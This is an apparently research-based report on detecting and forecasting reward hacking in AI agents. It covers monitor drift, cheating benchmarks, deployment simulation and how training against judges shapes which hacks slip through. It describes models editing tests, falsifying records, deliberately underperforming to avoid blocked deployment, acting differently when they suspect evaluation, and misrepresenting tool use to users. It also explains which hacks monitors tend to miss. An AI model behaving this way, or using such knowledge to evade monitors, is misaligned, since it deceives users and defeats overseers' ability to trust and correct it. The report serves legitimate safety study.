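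Deshpande and colleagues also distinguish syntactic hacks from semantic ones. Syntactic hacks exploit the mechanics of an evaluation, for example by altering a test or recognising its inputs. Semantic hacks meet the letter of a requirement but defeat its purpose, for example by padding code with comments so that it seems well documented. When a model correctly flagged a hack, the researchers scored how well the model's description matched the actual type. Scores were 0.6–0.95 for syntactic types and 0.0–0.4 for semantic ones. These scores don't measure how many hacks the models caught, but they suggest that good results on test tampering would not carry over to an agent that hacks in subtler ways.

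GPT-5.2's Detection Rate rose to 63% when it compared trajectories in groups instead of judging them one at a time. The models' descriptions of hacks improved sharply as group size rose from one to five, and less from five to ten. The descriptions were also better when 90% of the trajectories in a group were legitimate than when only 25% were.

A monitor that detects reward hacks by comparing answers to the same problem may have nothing to compare after deployment, because reinforcement learning often generates several answers to a problem but a user's request normally produces one. Such a monitor may also lose recall when the base rate of hacking rises, because it has fewer legitimate attempts to compare the hacks with. The simple rule that a new base rate changes only precision would then no longer hold.

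When the user in a trajectory failed to notice a hack and accepted the result, the models often treated this as approval and wrongly called the trajectory legitimate. A monitor for customers with different rules has to account for what each customer has agreed to, but it should not assume that a satisfied user knew about the hack and permitted it.

The low scores on TRACE may partly reflect how Deshpande and colleagues posed the question. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets, including TRACE, and tested inexpensive models on six of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite correctly classified 82.5% of the combined trajectories from TRACE and MALT, a collection of agent trajectories from the evaluation organisation METR. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have classified at least two thirds of TRACE correctly.

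These trajectories were still harder for the four strongest models tested on all six datasets. Their accuracy was 10.7–15.9 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7–28.4 points lower. But GPT-5 Nano, a weaker detector that flagged over a third of all legitimate attempts, was 9.4 points more accurate on the long trajectories. Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of datasets differ in length, tools, types of hack and labelling, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

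### A new model under the same monitor

Replacing the model can change the information available to a monitor, even if the tasks stay the same. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor for hacks by several models in command-line environments. Its AUC was 0.97 when it read the full record, including the agents' written reasoning, and 0.92 when it read only their actions and the results. At a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate attempts, the share of hacks it caught fell from 82% to 44%. A developer who switches to a model with hidden reasoning could face a similar loss.

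When the judge was given only actions, it was worst at detecting hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an AUC of 0.88, and best at detecting hacks by GPT-5.4, the same model as the judge. GPT-5.4 may be good at recognising its own style, or its hacks may be more obvious. Either way, recall measured on one model's hacks is not a reliable estimate of recall on another's.

A monitor may catch a smaller share of one model's hacks than another's because the models hack on different tasks, not because one hides its hacks better. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers compared gpt-oss-20b with versions trained to have a particular character, after rewarding all of them for hacking. On one coding benchmark, a monitor based on Haiku 4.5 that couldn't see the reasoning caught 86% of the original model's hacks but only 61% of the character-trained versions' hacks, with its threshold set to flag 2%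 of legitimate attempts. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the tasks on which each model hacked.

### Why random splits overstate durability

Researchers commonly estimate a detector's accuracy by randomly splitting their examples into a training set and a test set. Suppose a dataset contains 100 instances of a trick that agents use to end a program before its tests run. If 80% of the data goes into training, the detector will be trained on about 80 of these instances and will probably recognise the other 20 in the test set. After deployment, agents may find tricks that were not in the dataset, and accuracy on a random split does not measure how well the detector will catch them.

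Malware researchers have studied this problem for years. In the original *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that unrealistic test data had inflated the published F1 scores for Android malware detection, which were as high as 0.99. Kan and colleagues repeated and extended the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. A well-known detector, Drebin, had an F1 score of 0.85 under cross-validation, in which each part of the mixed data serves in turn as the test set. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, it scored 0.47. The score of a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Cross-validation had let the detectors see examples from most malware families before the test, but new families keep appearing once a detector is in use.

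These numbers should not be applied directly to reward hacking. The cross-validated detectors trained on data from all five years and the others on a single year, so part of the gap may come from having less data. Malware authors also try to avoid detection, so the decline probably includes adaptation as well as drift. The three rules that Kan and colleagues propose for fair tests are more transferable:

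- All training examples must be older than all test examples. For reward hacking, developers could train a monitor on hacks by earlier models and test it on hacks by later ones.
- Malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. Similarly, if the hacks in a dataset come from one model and the honest answers from another, a monitor may learn to tell the models apart.
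- The share of malicious examples in the test must be realistic, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android apps. TRACE breaks this rule if hacks are rare in use, since 52% of its trajectories contain them.

Quan and colleagues come close to testing durability by holding out whole datasets. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacks and obtained an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from datasets it had trained on. When they left out one dataset at a time and tested the model on it, the AUC averaged 0.895 and was 0.742 for TRACE. The 0.997 pools all examples and the 0.895 averages over datasets, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the loss. They point out that a random split lets a detector exploit recurring templates, formatting and methods of labelling. A change in format alone could make the detector fail. After training on free-text answers, the model scored 0.445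 on multiple-choice questions, which is below both chance and its score before training (0.587).

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on ordinary data and the other only on hacks, then tests it on other versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data.

*RH-Detect* separates its data by source and *HACKTRACE* by programming problem, so neither can show how much accuracy a reward-hacking monitor loses per month or per model release. The closest example of measuring change over time for language models is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It uses dated jailbreaks and ordinary requests because both change over time and most existing datasets have no dates.

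### Mitigations that carry over

Some changes barely affect a detector's performance. Akter and colleagues set their detection thresholds on Llama-3-8B and applied them unchanged to Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B. The F1 scores were 0.741 and 0.727, compared with 0.732 on Llama-3-8B. Using a detector on a task it had not been calibrated for lowered the score by less than two points, and switching judges lowered it by about two. Akter and colleagues argue that the judge's weaknesses determine which tricks work, so different models learn the same ones. This fits the poor results on confident hallucination, where the kind of hack changes rather than the model.

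Jiang and colleagues tested a change of prompt. Their original instructions for problems with read-only tests told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and named hard-coding as acceptable. When they removed this permission, the share of attempts with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). The same detectors, with unchanged thresholds, each caught 70–87% of these shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts.

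Two of the detectors, which had caught 91–93% of shortcuts in the main test, now caught 70% and 78%. The sample of 37 shortcuts on 10 problems is too small for a precise comparison, but the detectors clearly remained useful after the base rate of shortcuts fell more than twentyfold.

Removing the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt did not reduce shortcuts on problems with editable tests, and the same detectors caught 76–96% of the shortcuts. They also flagged 1.5–3.0% of honest attempts, although their thresholds had been set to flag 1% in the main test. The prompt change probably did not cause the higher rate, because honest attempts on these problems received almost the same detector scores as before. The 1% was an average over problems with and without editable tests, and the rate was probably always higher for those with editable tests.

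Training against hacking can also carry over to new tasks, as the *Countdown-Code* penalties did when the models moved from puzzles to programming problems. In Quan and colleagues' experiment, training improved detection on five of the six held-out datasets. The AUC on one of these, a collection of realistic code and literary hacks, rose from 0.745 to 0.984. The exception was School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with openly exploitable scoring rules, where the AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

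In most of these cases, the hacks after the change still left the kind of evidence that the detector had learned to use. That would explain why a monitor can keep working after a change of model or prompt and then fail when agents adopt a different exploit. This explanation doesn't help developers much to predict when a monitor will fail, because they rarely know in advance which exploit will come next.

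### Labels that arrive late

Developers could measure a monitor's accuracy over time if they knew which attempts were hacks. Most drift detectors work this way, by tracking correct and incorrect predictions, according to the survey of delayed and partly labelled data. A small experiment in the survey used 100,000 generated examples, with abrupt changes after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. When labels were available immediately, most alarms came right after a change.

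The label that records whether an output was a reward hack may come much later than the output. A programmer might accept a patch and discover weeks afterwards that it only worked on the tested inputs. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) formalizes delayed labels by having the input x arrive at time n and its label y at time n + l, where the delay l may be random. If labels take three months and the developer replaces the model every two, each label describes a model that is no longer in use. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that standard methods for adapting to drift assume immediate labels, and treats the ratio of delay to drift as an open question.

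Developers can partly address this by watching the monitor's inputs, which requires no labels. A sudden increase in web searches or unfamiliar commands would give developers an early warning that the monitor needs checking. The warning may be false, since a monitor can keep working on unfamiliar inputs. Watching inputs can also miss a customer's change to the rules about test edits, because the inputs may stay the same.

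The labels that do arrive can be misleading if they cover only some of the attempts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns of selection bias when researchers calculate errors only where labels are known. This bias arises with a hack monitor when people review only the attempts it flags. Suppose that agents commit 1,000 hacks a month and that the monitor also raises 60 false alarms. With the stress test's recall from the earlier example, a shift from 90/10 to 50/50 in the kinds of hack would lower the number caught from 702 to 453 and raise the number missed from 298 to 547. The reviewers would see precision slip from 92% to 88%, and they might conclude from the smaller number of flags that hacking had declined.

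## Why a model can behave well in tests and hack in use

A model may hack less in tests than in use, even when the tasks, tools and rules stay the same. Safety training may have changed its behaviour only in the situations the training covered, which are often the ones developers also test. Or the model may behave well because it detects that it is probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness). Developers can close gaps in coverage by training and testing on more kinds of situations, but more tests don't help if the model can distinguish them from real work.

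### Safety training with gaps

A model's statements about cheating poorly predict what it does as an agent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in scoring code and subverted task setups, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. A developer who tested the models only by asking them questions in chat would have missed this behavior.

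The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem when it asked newer models about their conduct after a task. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Training can reduce one kind of misbehaviour in a model while another kind increases. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the released version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a version from late in its reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training. In one simulated task, the model has to record values that exceed a limit, and it can falsify them to avoid a penalty. It did so in 95.2% of attempts before safety training and 0.7% at release. In another task, the model learns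 that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, and it can deliberately answer badly. It did so more often at release, with the rate rising from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Neither task is a standard case of reward hacking, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes between the two versions. But a developer who tested only on the first task would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

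Hacking can spread well beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* presents 8,993 tasks that differ in how much harm a hack would do and in whether anyone is overseeing the work. A model fine-tuned on hacks that do minor harm also hacked much more often where the harm would be serious. The o3 results suggest that safety training doesn't always spread as readily, so gaps in its coverage matter more than they otherwise would.

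Current models also cheat much more on some kinds of task than on others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories, including software engineering and creative writing, but cheated in 62% of attempts at mathematical research. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in creative writing. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 5% of software tasks and 98% of attempts at mathematics.

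Developers may have trained hardest against cheating in software, the setting for much of the research on reward hacking. But CheatBench cannot confirm this, because cheating is more tempting in some of its categories than in others. Most contain a planted clue that leads to the answer, whereas in software engineering the agent has to search the project's history for an existing fix.

### Models that reason about the grader

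Schoen and Nitishinskaya study what they call metagaming, which is broader than evaluation awareness. A model metagames when it reasons about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, beyond what the task describes. It can do this without working out whether the task is a test. For example, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation, and it may ignore the same instruction when it infers that there is no monitor.

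This reasoning became more common while o3 was learning to solve harder problems. Over part of its reinforcement learning for capability, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model remarked that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment evaluations. The model made no such remarks in capability evaluations, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of evaluation. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

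Incentives seem to matter more. In the task where a high score blocks deployment, reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. It did not increase when the rule was reversed so that a low score would block deployment.

Metagaming is also hard to find with a keyword search. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or overseeing it. When reasoning about deception, evaluation or alignment, it also used "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

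Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming, the model's reasoning about oversight. In a task where the model is given coding work it cannot do and may falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the task with falsified records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the misbehaviour fell too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. If it only stopped writing them down, it might still falsify records when it thinks nobody will check.

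Metagaming increased during o3's training while successful reward hacking remained very rare, so the two are distinct. In actual use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of these cases showed the model recognising that it was deployed. The figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down.

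An earlier study of o3 found that recognising an alignment test affected how often the model misbehaved. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the attempts in which they voiced a suspicion that the task was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This gap may partly reflect which agents found the planted clue, a common reason for suspicion. An agent that never finds the clue cannot suspect that it is bait and usually cannot cheat with it either. A fairer comparison would include only agents that had found the clue.

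Knowing that it is being evaluated doesn't always stop a model from cheating. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who would assess its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it found a file with a colleague's work. It reasoned that using the work would misrepresent its abilities "in this evaluation" and that it should not look, then opened the file in its next step.

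In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than on stealing the answers.

### What the published rates count

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives it a reward hacking rate of 4.1%. The figures come from different benchmarks, and neither is the probability that the model will cheat on a customer's next task.

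The 11% comes from CheatBench. Its tasks make clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata names a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the file name, but reading the file or trying to read it counts as cheating. In most categories, the rate is the share of attempts in which the agent cheated at least once. For software engineering, it is the share of tasks on which the agent cheated in any attempt. The sycophancy score instead measures how far the model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests.

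The overall rate is the unweighted average of the ten categories. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62% in mathematics, 20% in biology, 10% each in visual tasks, menial computation and sycophancy, and zero in the other five, for an average of 11.2%. Mathematics accounts for more than half of that. A company that used the model only for tasks like those in the software category would expect a rate near zero, while a mathematics department might see a rate closer to 62%.

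CheatBench also gives agents more reason to cheat than ordinary work does, because honest work cannot pass the checker on several of its tasks. In a contest to count jigsaw pieces, the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and the writing grader reports a match only for text nearly identical to another candidate's. Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when a task becomes difficult, and they deliberately made success appear possible. The cheating rates they report therefore describe agents whose honest attempts may keep failing. Wu and Tang likewise found that a small model kept solving problems honestly as long as they were easy enough.

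Phan and colleagues point out that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted, so it does not prove the agent is honest either.

The 4.1% comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks published by the AI security company Gray Swan. One of them measures reward hacking, in the usual sense of the term, across 25 scenarios. iAfrica and the Bulgarian news site Fakti both report that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the tracker must average over repeated attempts or use scores finer than yes or no.

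Three models appear in the same version in both sets of results.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than Gemini and Grok on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks rank Gemini and Grok in opposite orders. The CheatBench rate is 2.7 times the tracker's for Claude and 1.2 times for Gemini, so no constant factor converts one benchmark's rates into the other's. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 47% on CheatBench with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on the tracker would be even less useful, because both the model and the test differ.

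AISI's study covers only cybersecurity. In each task, a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system within set limits. Cheating means taking a shortcut to the goal by leaving those limits or breaking an explicit rule. A language model acts as a monitor, reading the full record of each attempt and flagging any cheating, whether or not it succeeds. All five models sometimes cheated, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

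The conditions of such tests can differ from those of public use. In a separate exercise with seven models, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. AISI notes that the public does not have access to models with this combination of settings.

### Why one rate does not predict another

Counting rules alone can greatly change how much cheating is reported. Several groups have looked for cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, counted tasks that agents solved by finding the answer online, and found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes another audit, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, in which 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%) relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. *Every Model Cheats* itself also counts failed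 attempts and probing of the test infrastructure, and it counts a search as cheating if the query shows that the agent was looking for the solution.

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a task and solve it in 400 of them. They try to cheat in 100 attempts, and 10 of these succeed through cheating. The rate of attempted cheating is 10%, but only 2.5% of the successes are due to cheating. The 2.5% helps show whether a benchmark score is inflated, but anyone worried about what an agent might do on a company's network needs the 10%.

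The prompt's wording matters at least as much. Phan and colleagues added a short reminder to their prompts and repeated the tests on four agents. The table gives the average scores over the ten categories.

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to work independently | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
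| With "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

GPT-6 Astra cheats more than Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 with the original prompt, but far less than both with either reminder. A benchmark that spells out its rules may therefore rank models differently from one that relies on common sense. The benchmark with explicit rules may also underestimate cheating by users' agents, since users rarely list everything an agent must not do. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that such reminders can sometimes manage the problem but imprecise instructions can have unintended consequences.

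Small changes to the task can have a similar effect. In one chess test, researchers told agents that the aim was to measure their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. Agents could call a chess engine from the test environment. The researchers counted this as cheating, although the test left unclear whether such help was allowed. GPT-6 Astra called the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed the stated opponents to "other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance.

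Cheating rates also depend on the harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of attempts in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one, averaged over nine categories. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed (51.7% and 49.2%), but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. A company that builds its own harness therefore cannot assume a published rate applies to its product.

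Researchers also disagree about whether cheating is becoming more common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. AISI sees no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating among the five models it studied, and suggests that training methods matter more. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, partly because the older models found fewer of the planted clues. But GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the creative writing tasks, compared with 35% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

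These findings are compatible because AISI compared a few recent models on one type of task, while CheatBench compared models about a year apart on tasks where an agent must explore before it can cheat. An older model may have a low cheating rate only because it is bad at finding loopholes, and this protection disappears when a more capable model replaces it.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing a new model on what users actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

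1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They remove information that could identify users, keep each conversation up to the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to that message, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
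4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for an LLM judge and count how often the judge finds it. This rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Simulating deployment with real conversations gives a model few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether conversations came from an evaluation, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of examples from traditional benchmarks. The method can therefore largely avoid the distortion that evaluation awareness causes, at least in chat.

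The main trial covered 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 Thinking, including prohibited content and misaligned actions such as deceiving a user about tool use. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed their forecasts before looking at the deployment measurements. But the forecasts used a method that was changed after the model's release, so they are not quite pre-release predictions.

They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past, which OpenAI already used for its safety reports. It covers only prohibited content. The second assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

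In the 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Most of these cases must come from retrospective tests on earlier releases, because only four of the relevant behaviours changed that much with GPT-5.4. Including behaviours that the difficult prompts do not cover, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

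Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was not lower, so the registered test did not show that it was better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was often accurate. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all the releases, its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 7 or 15.

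All these comparisons use the same judges before and after release. If a judge misses a subtle hack in both sets of conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

### Calculator hacking

The trial includes a real case of what OpenAI classes as reward hacking. In this "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. It was GPT-5.1's most frequent misaligned behaviour, and it presumably earned reward in training because it looked like research, though the user got none.

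When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with its predecessor, their audit found the behaviour, and they conclude that the method would have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they found in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The case is a good argument for testing on ordinary requests, because nobody had to think of the hack in advance. The conversations used for the simulation did not have to contain the hack, since GPT-5.1 produced it itself.

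Once the hack was known, however, the simulation underestimated how often it occurred. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the largest error for that model.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment again. The model and the requests were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For chat, the realism of the tools therefore mattered more than changes in what users asked between releases.

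This makes other reward hacks harder to forecast, because many of them depend on tools. A coding agent can hack by editing tests or reading files it should not use. If a simulation gets the files or the tools' responses wrong, it may remove the opportunity to hack or create a false one.

OpenAI has tried to solve this by having another language model imitate the tools. It used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate the use of GPT-5.5. The imitating model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. Another model tried to tell real records from simulated ones. The simulated records passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, compared with 11.6% before the simulation was improved. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4, the rates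 of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one company's internal test of a model already in use.

### What a replay cannot show

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled 100 million messages a day could still produce up to 500 cases of such a behaviour daily. If a hack occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures, even though models recognise such tests more easily.

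The main study excluded business accounts, coding agents, programs that call the model directly and conversations with attached files. Many of the hacks described so far would occur in these settings. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it does not show how users would respond to the new model or what they would ask next. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but users may still make new kinds of requests when a model becomes more capable.

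Researchers outside the company cannot see its users' conversations. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with this error could still help an outside auditor compare models.

Finally, detecting some behaviours depends on reading the model's written reasoning. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in this reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. OpenAI warns that its method may miss misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

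## How policies adapt to the monitors used in training

A model can become hard to monitor without intending to hide anything, simply because the monitor's verdicts affect its reward. Suppose developers subtract points whenever a judge flags an answer. Training then maximises the test score minus the judge's penalties, so the judge becomes part of the proxy reward. A hack that the judge misses gets the same reward as a correct answer, and on a difficult problem it is much easier to produce.

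The policy adapts through selection. Suppose Wong and colleagues' model writes 16 answers to a coding problem, five of them hacks, and the judge flags four of the five. The unflagged hack keeps its full score, and training makes whatever sets it apart from the other four slightly more common. After hundreds of steps, the remaining hacks tend to be ones the judge does not flag.

### Random errors and systematic errors

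Real monitors miss some kinds of hack more often than others, so a policy can lower its penalties either by hacking less or by switching to the kinds that are missed more often. If a monitor missed one hack in ten purely at random, changing the hack would not make a miss more likely, and the policy could lower its penalties only by hacking less.

Wong and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in the environment where an answer can overwrite its own tests. They knew which answers were hacks, so they built artificial monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels. They compared these with two real monitors. One was an activation probe trained on deceptive and sycophantic answers unrelated to the coding problems. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not this loophole. A flagged answer lost 3 points, as many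 as it could earn by passing the tests. They ran each condition for 400 steps with ten random seeds.

Most runs with the real monitors still ended in hacking. In those runs, models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer, so training did little to improve their programming. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

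Before training, the judge correctly classified 86% of a set of stored answers. In three runs that the researchers examined more closely, its accuracy dropped by "43%". They don't specify whether this means percentage points, which would leave the judge at about 43%, or a share of the original accuracy, which would leave it at about 49%. Three judges that played no part in the training also lost accuracy on these runs: 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With only three runs, the margins of error are wide (19% to 50% for DeepSeek).

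Some of the original judge's drop in accuracy may come from hacks becoming more common rather than from adaptation. It recognised 67% of the stored hacks and over 96% of the legitimate answers, so its accuracy falls as the share of hacks rises, even if each hack is as recognisable as before. If every answer were a hack, its accuracy would be 67%, about 18 points lower than on the stored answers. GLM 5.1 has the same weakness. But Kimi and DeepSeek recognised 87% and 84% of the stored hacks, so a higher share of hacks could lower their accuracy by at most about 5 points. Most of their drop must come from changes in the answers themselves.

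This is a problem because a developer might train a model against one judge and monitor it after deployment with another, expecting the second to be independent. In these runs, the second judge would have missed much of what the first one missed. Wong and colleagues think the judges may share weaknesses, but they also suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented the effect.

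Researchers looked for signs of selection by having a language model list features of the answers and checking which ones correlated with the judge's errors. The feature most closely associated with being caught appeared in 42% of hacks without a monitor and 6% under the judge. A feature associated with being missed rose from 5% to 29%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors (the strongest correlation was 0.17), so no single feature explains the failure.

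A monitor can also perform poorly before the policy has had much time to adapt. In another environment, the model writes short biographies, earns reward for including many facts, and learns to invent them. A probe that caught 68% of hacks in a test on stored answers caught only about 30% as hacking emerged. At that early stage, the probe may simply have been poor at recognising this model's invented facts.

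### When hacking pays

Whether a policy ends up hacking also depends on what a hack earns after penalties. In the coding environment, a successful hack scores 3.5 points. An honest answer that compiles scores 0.5, plus 3 if it is correct. Let p be the share of problems the model solves honestly, and let a be the accuracy of a monitor that is equally accurate on hacks and honest answers. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

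hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a)

where the last term is the cost of false positives. The two are equal when

a = 1 − p/2.

The monitor must be more accurate when the problems are harder. If the model solves 35% of the problems, honest work earns more reward than reward hacking only when the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. If it solves 10%, the monitor must be more than 95% accurate.

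For a 90% accurate monitor, the formulas give 0.8 points for hacking and about 1.25 for honest work, the same figures that Wong and colleagues give. Wong and colleagues mention penalties only on "correct attempts", but the 1.25 requires penalties on 10% of all honest attempts, including those that fail the tests.

Real monitors are not equally accurate on hacks and honest answers. For a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f, honest work pays better when

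r − f > 1 − p.

At a solve rate of 35%, recall must therefore exceed the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The table applies this threshold to the artificial monitors and to the error rates the researchers measured for real monitors before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Hacking earns | Honest work earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
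| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

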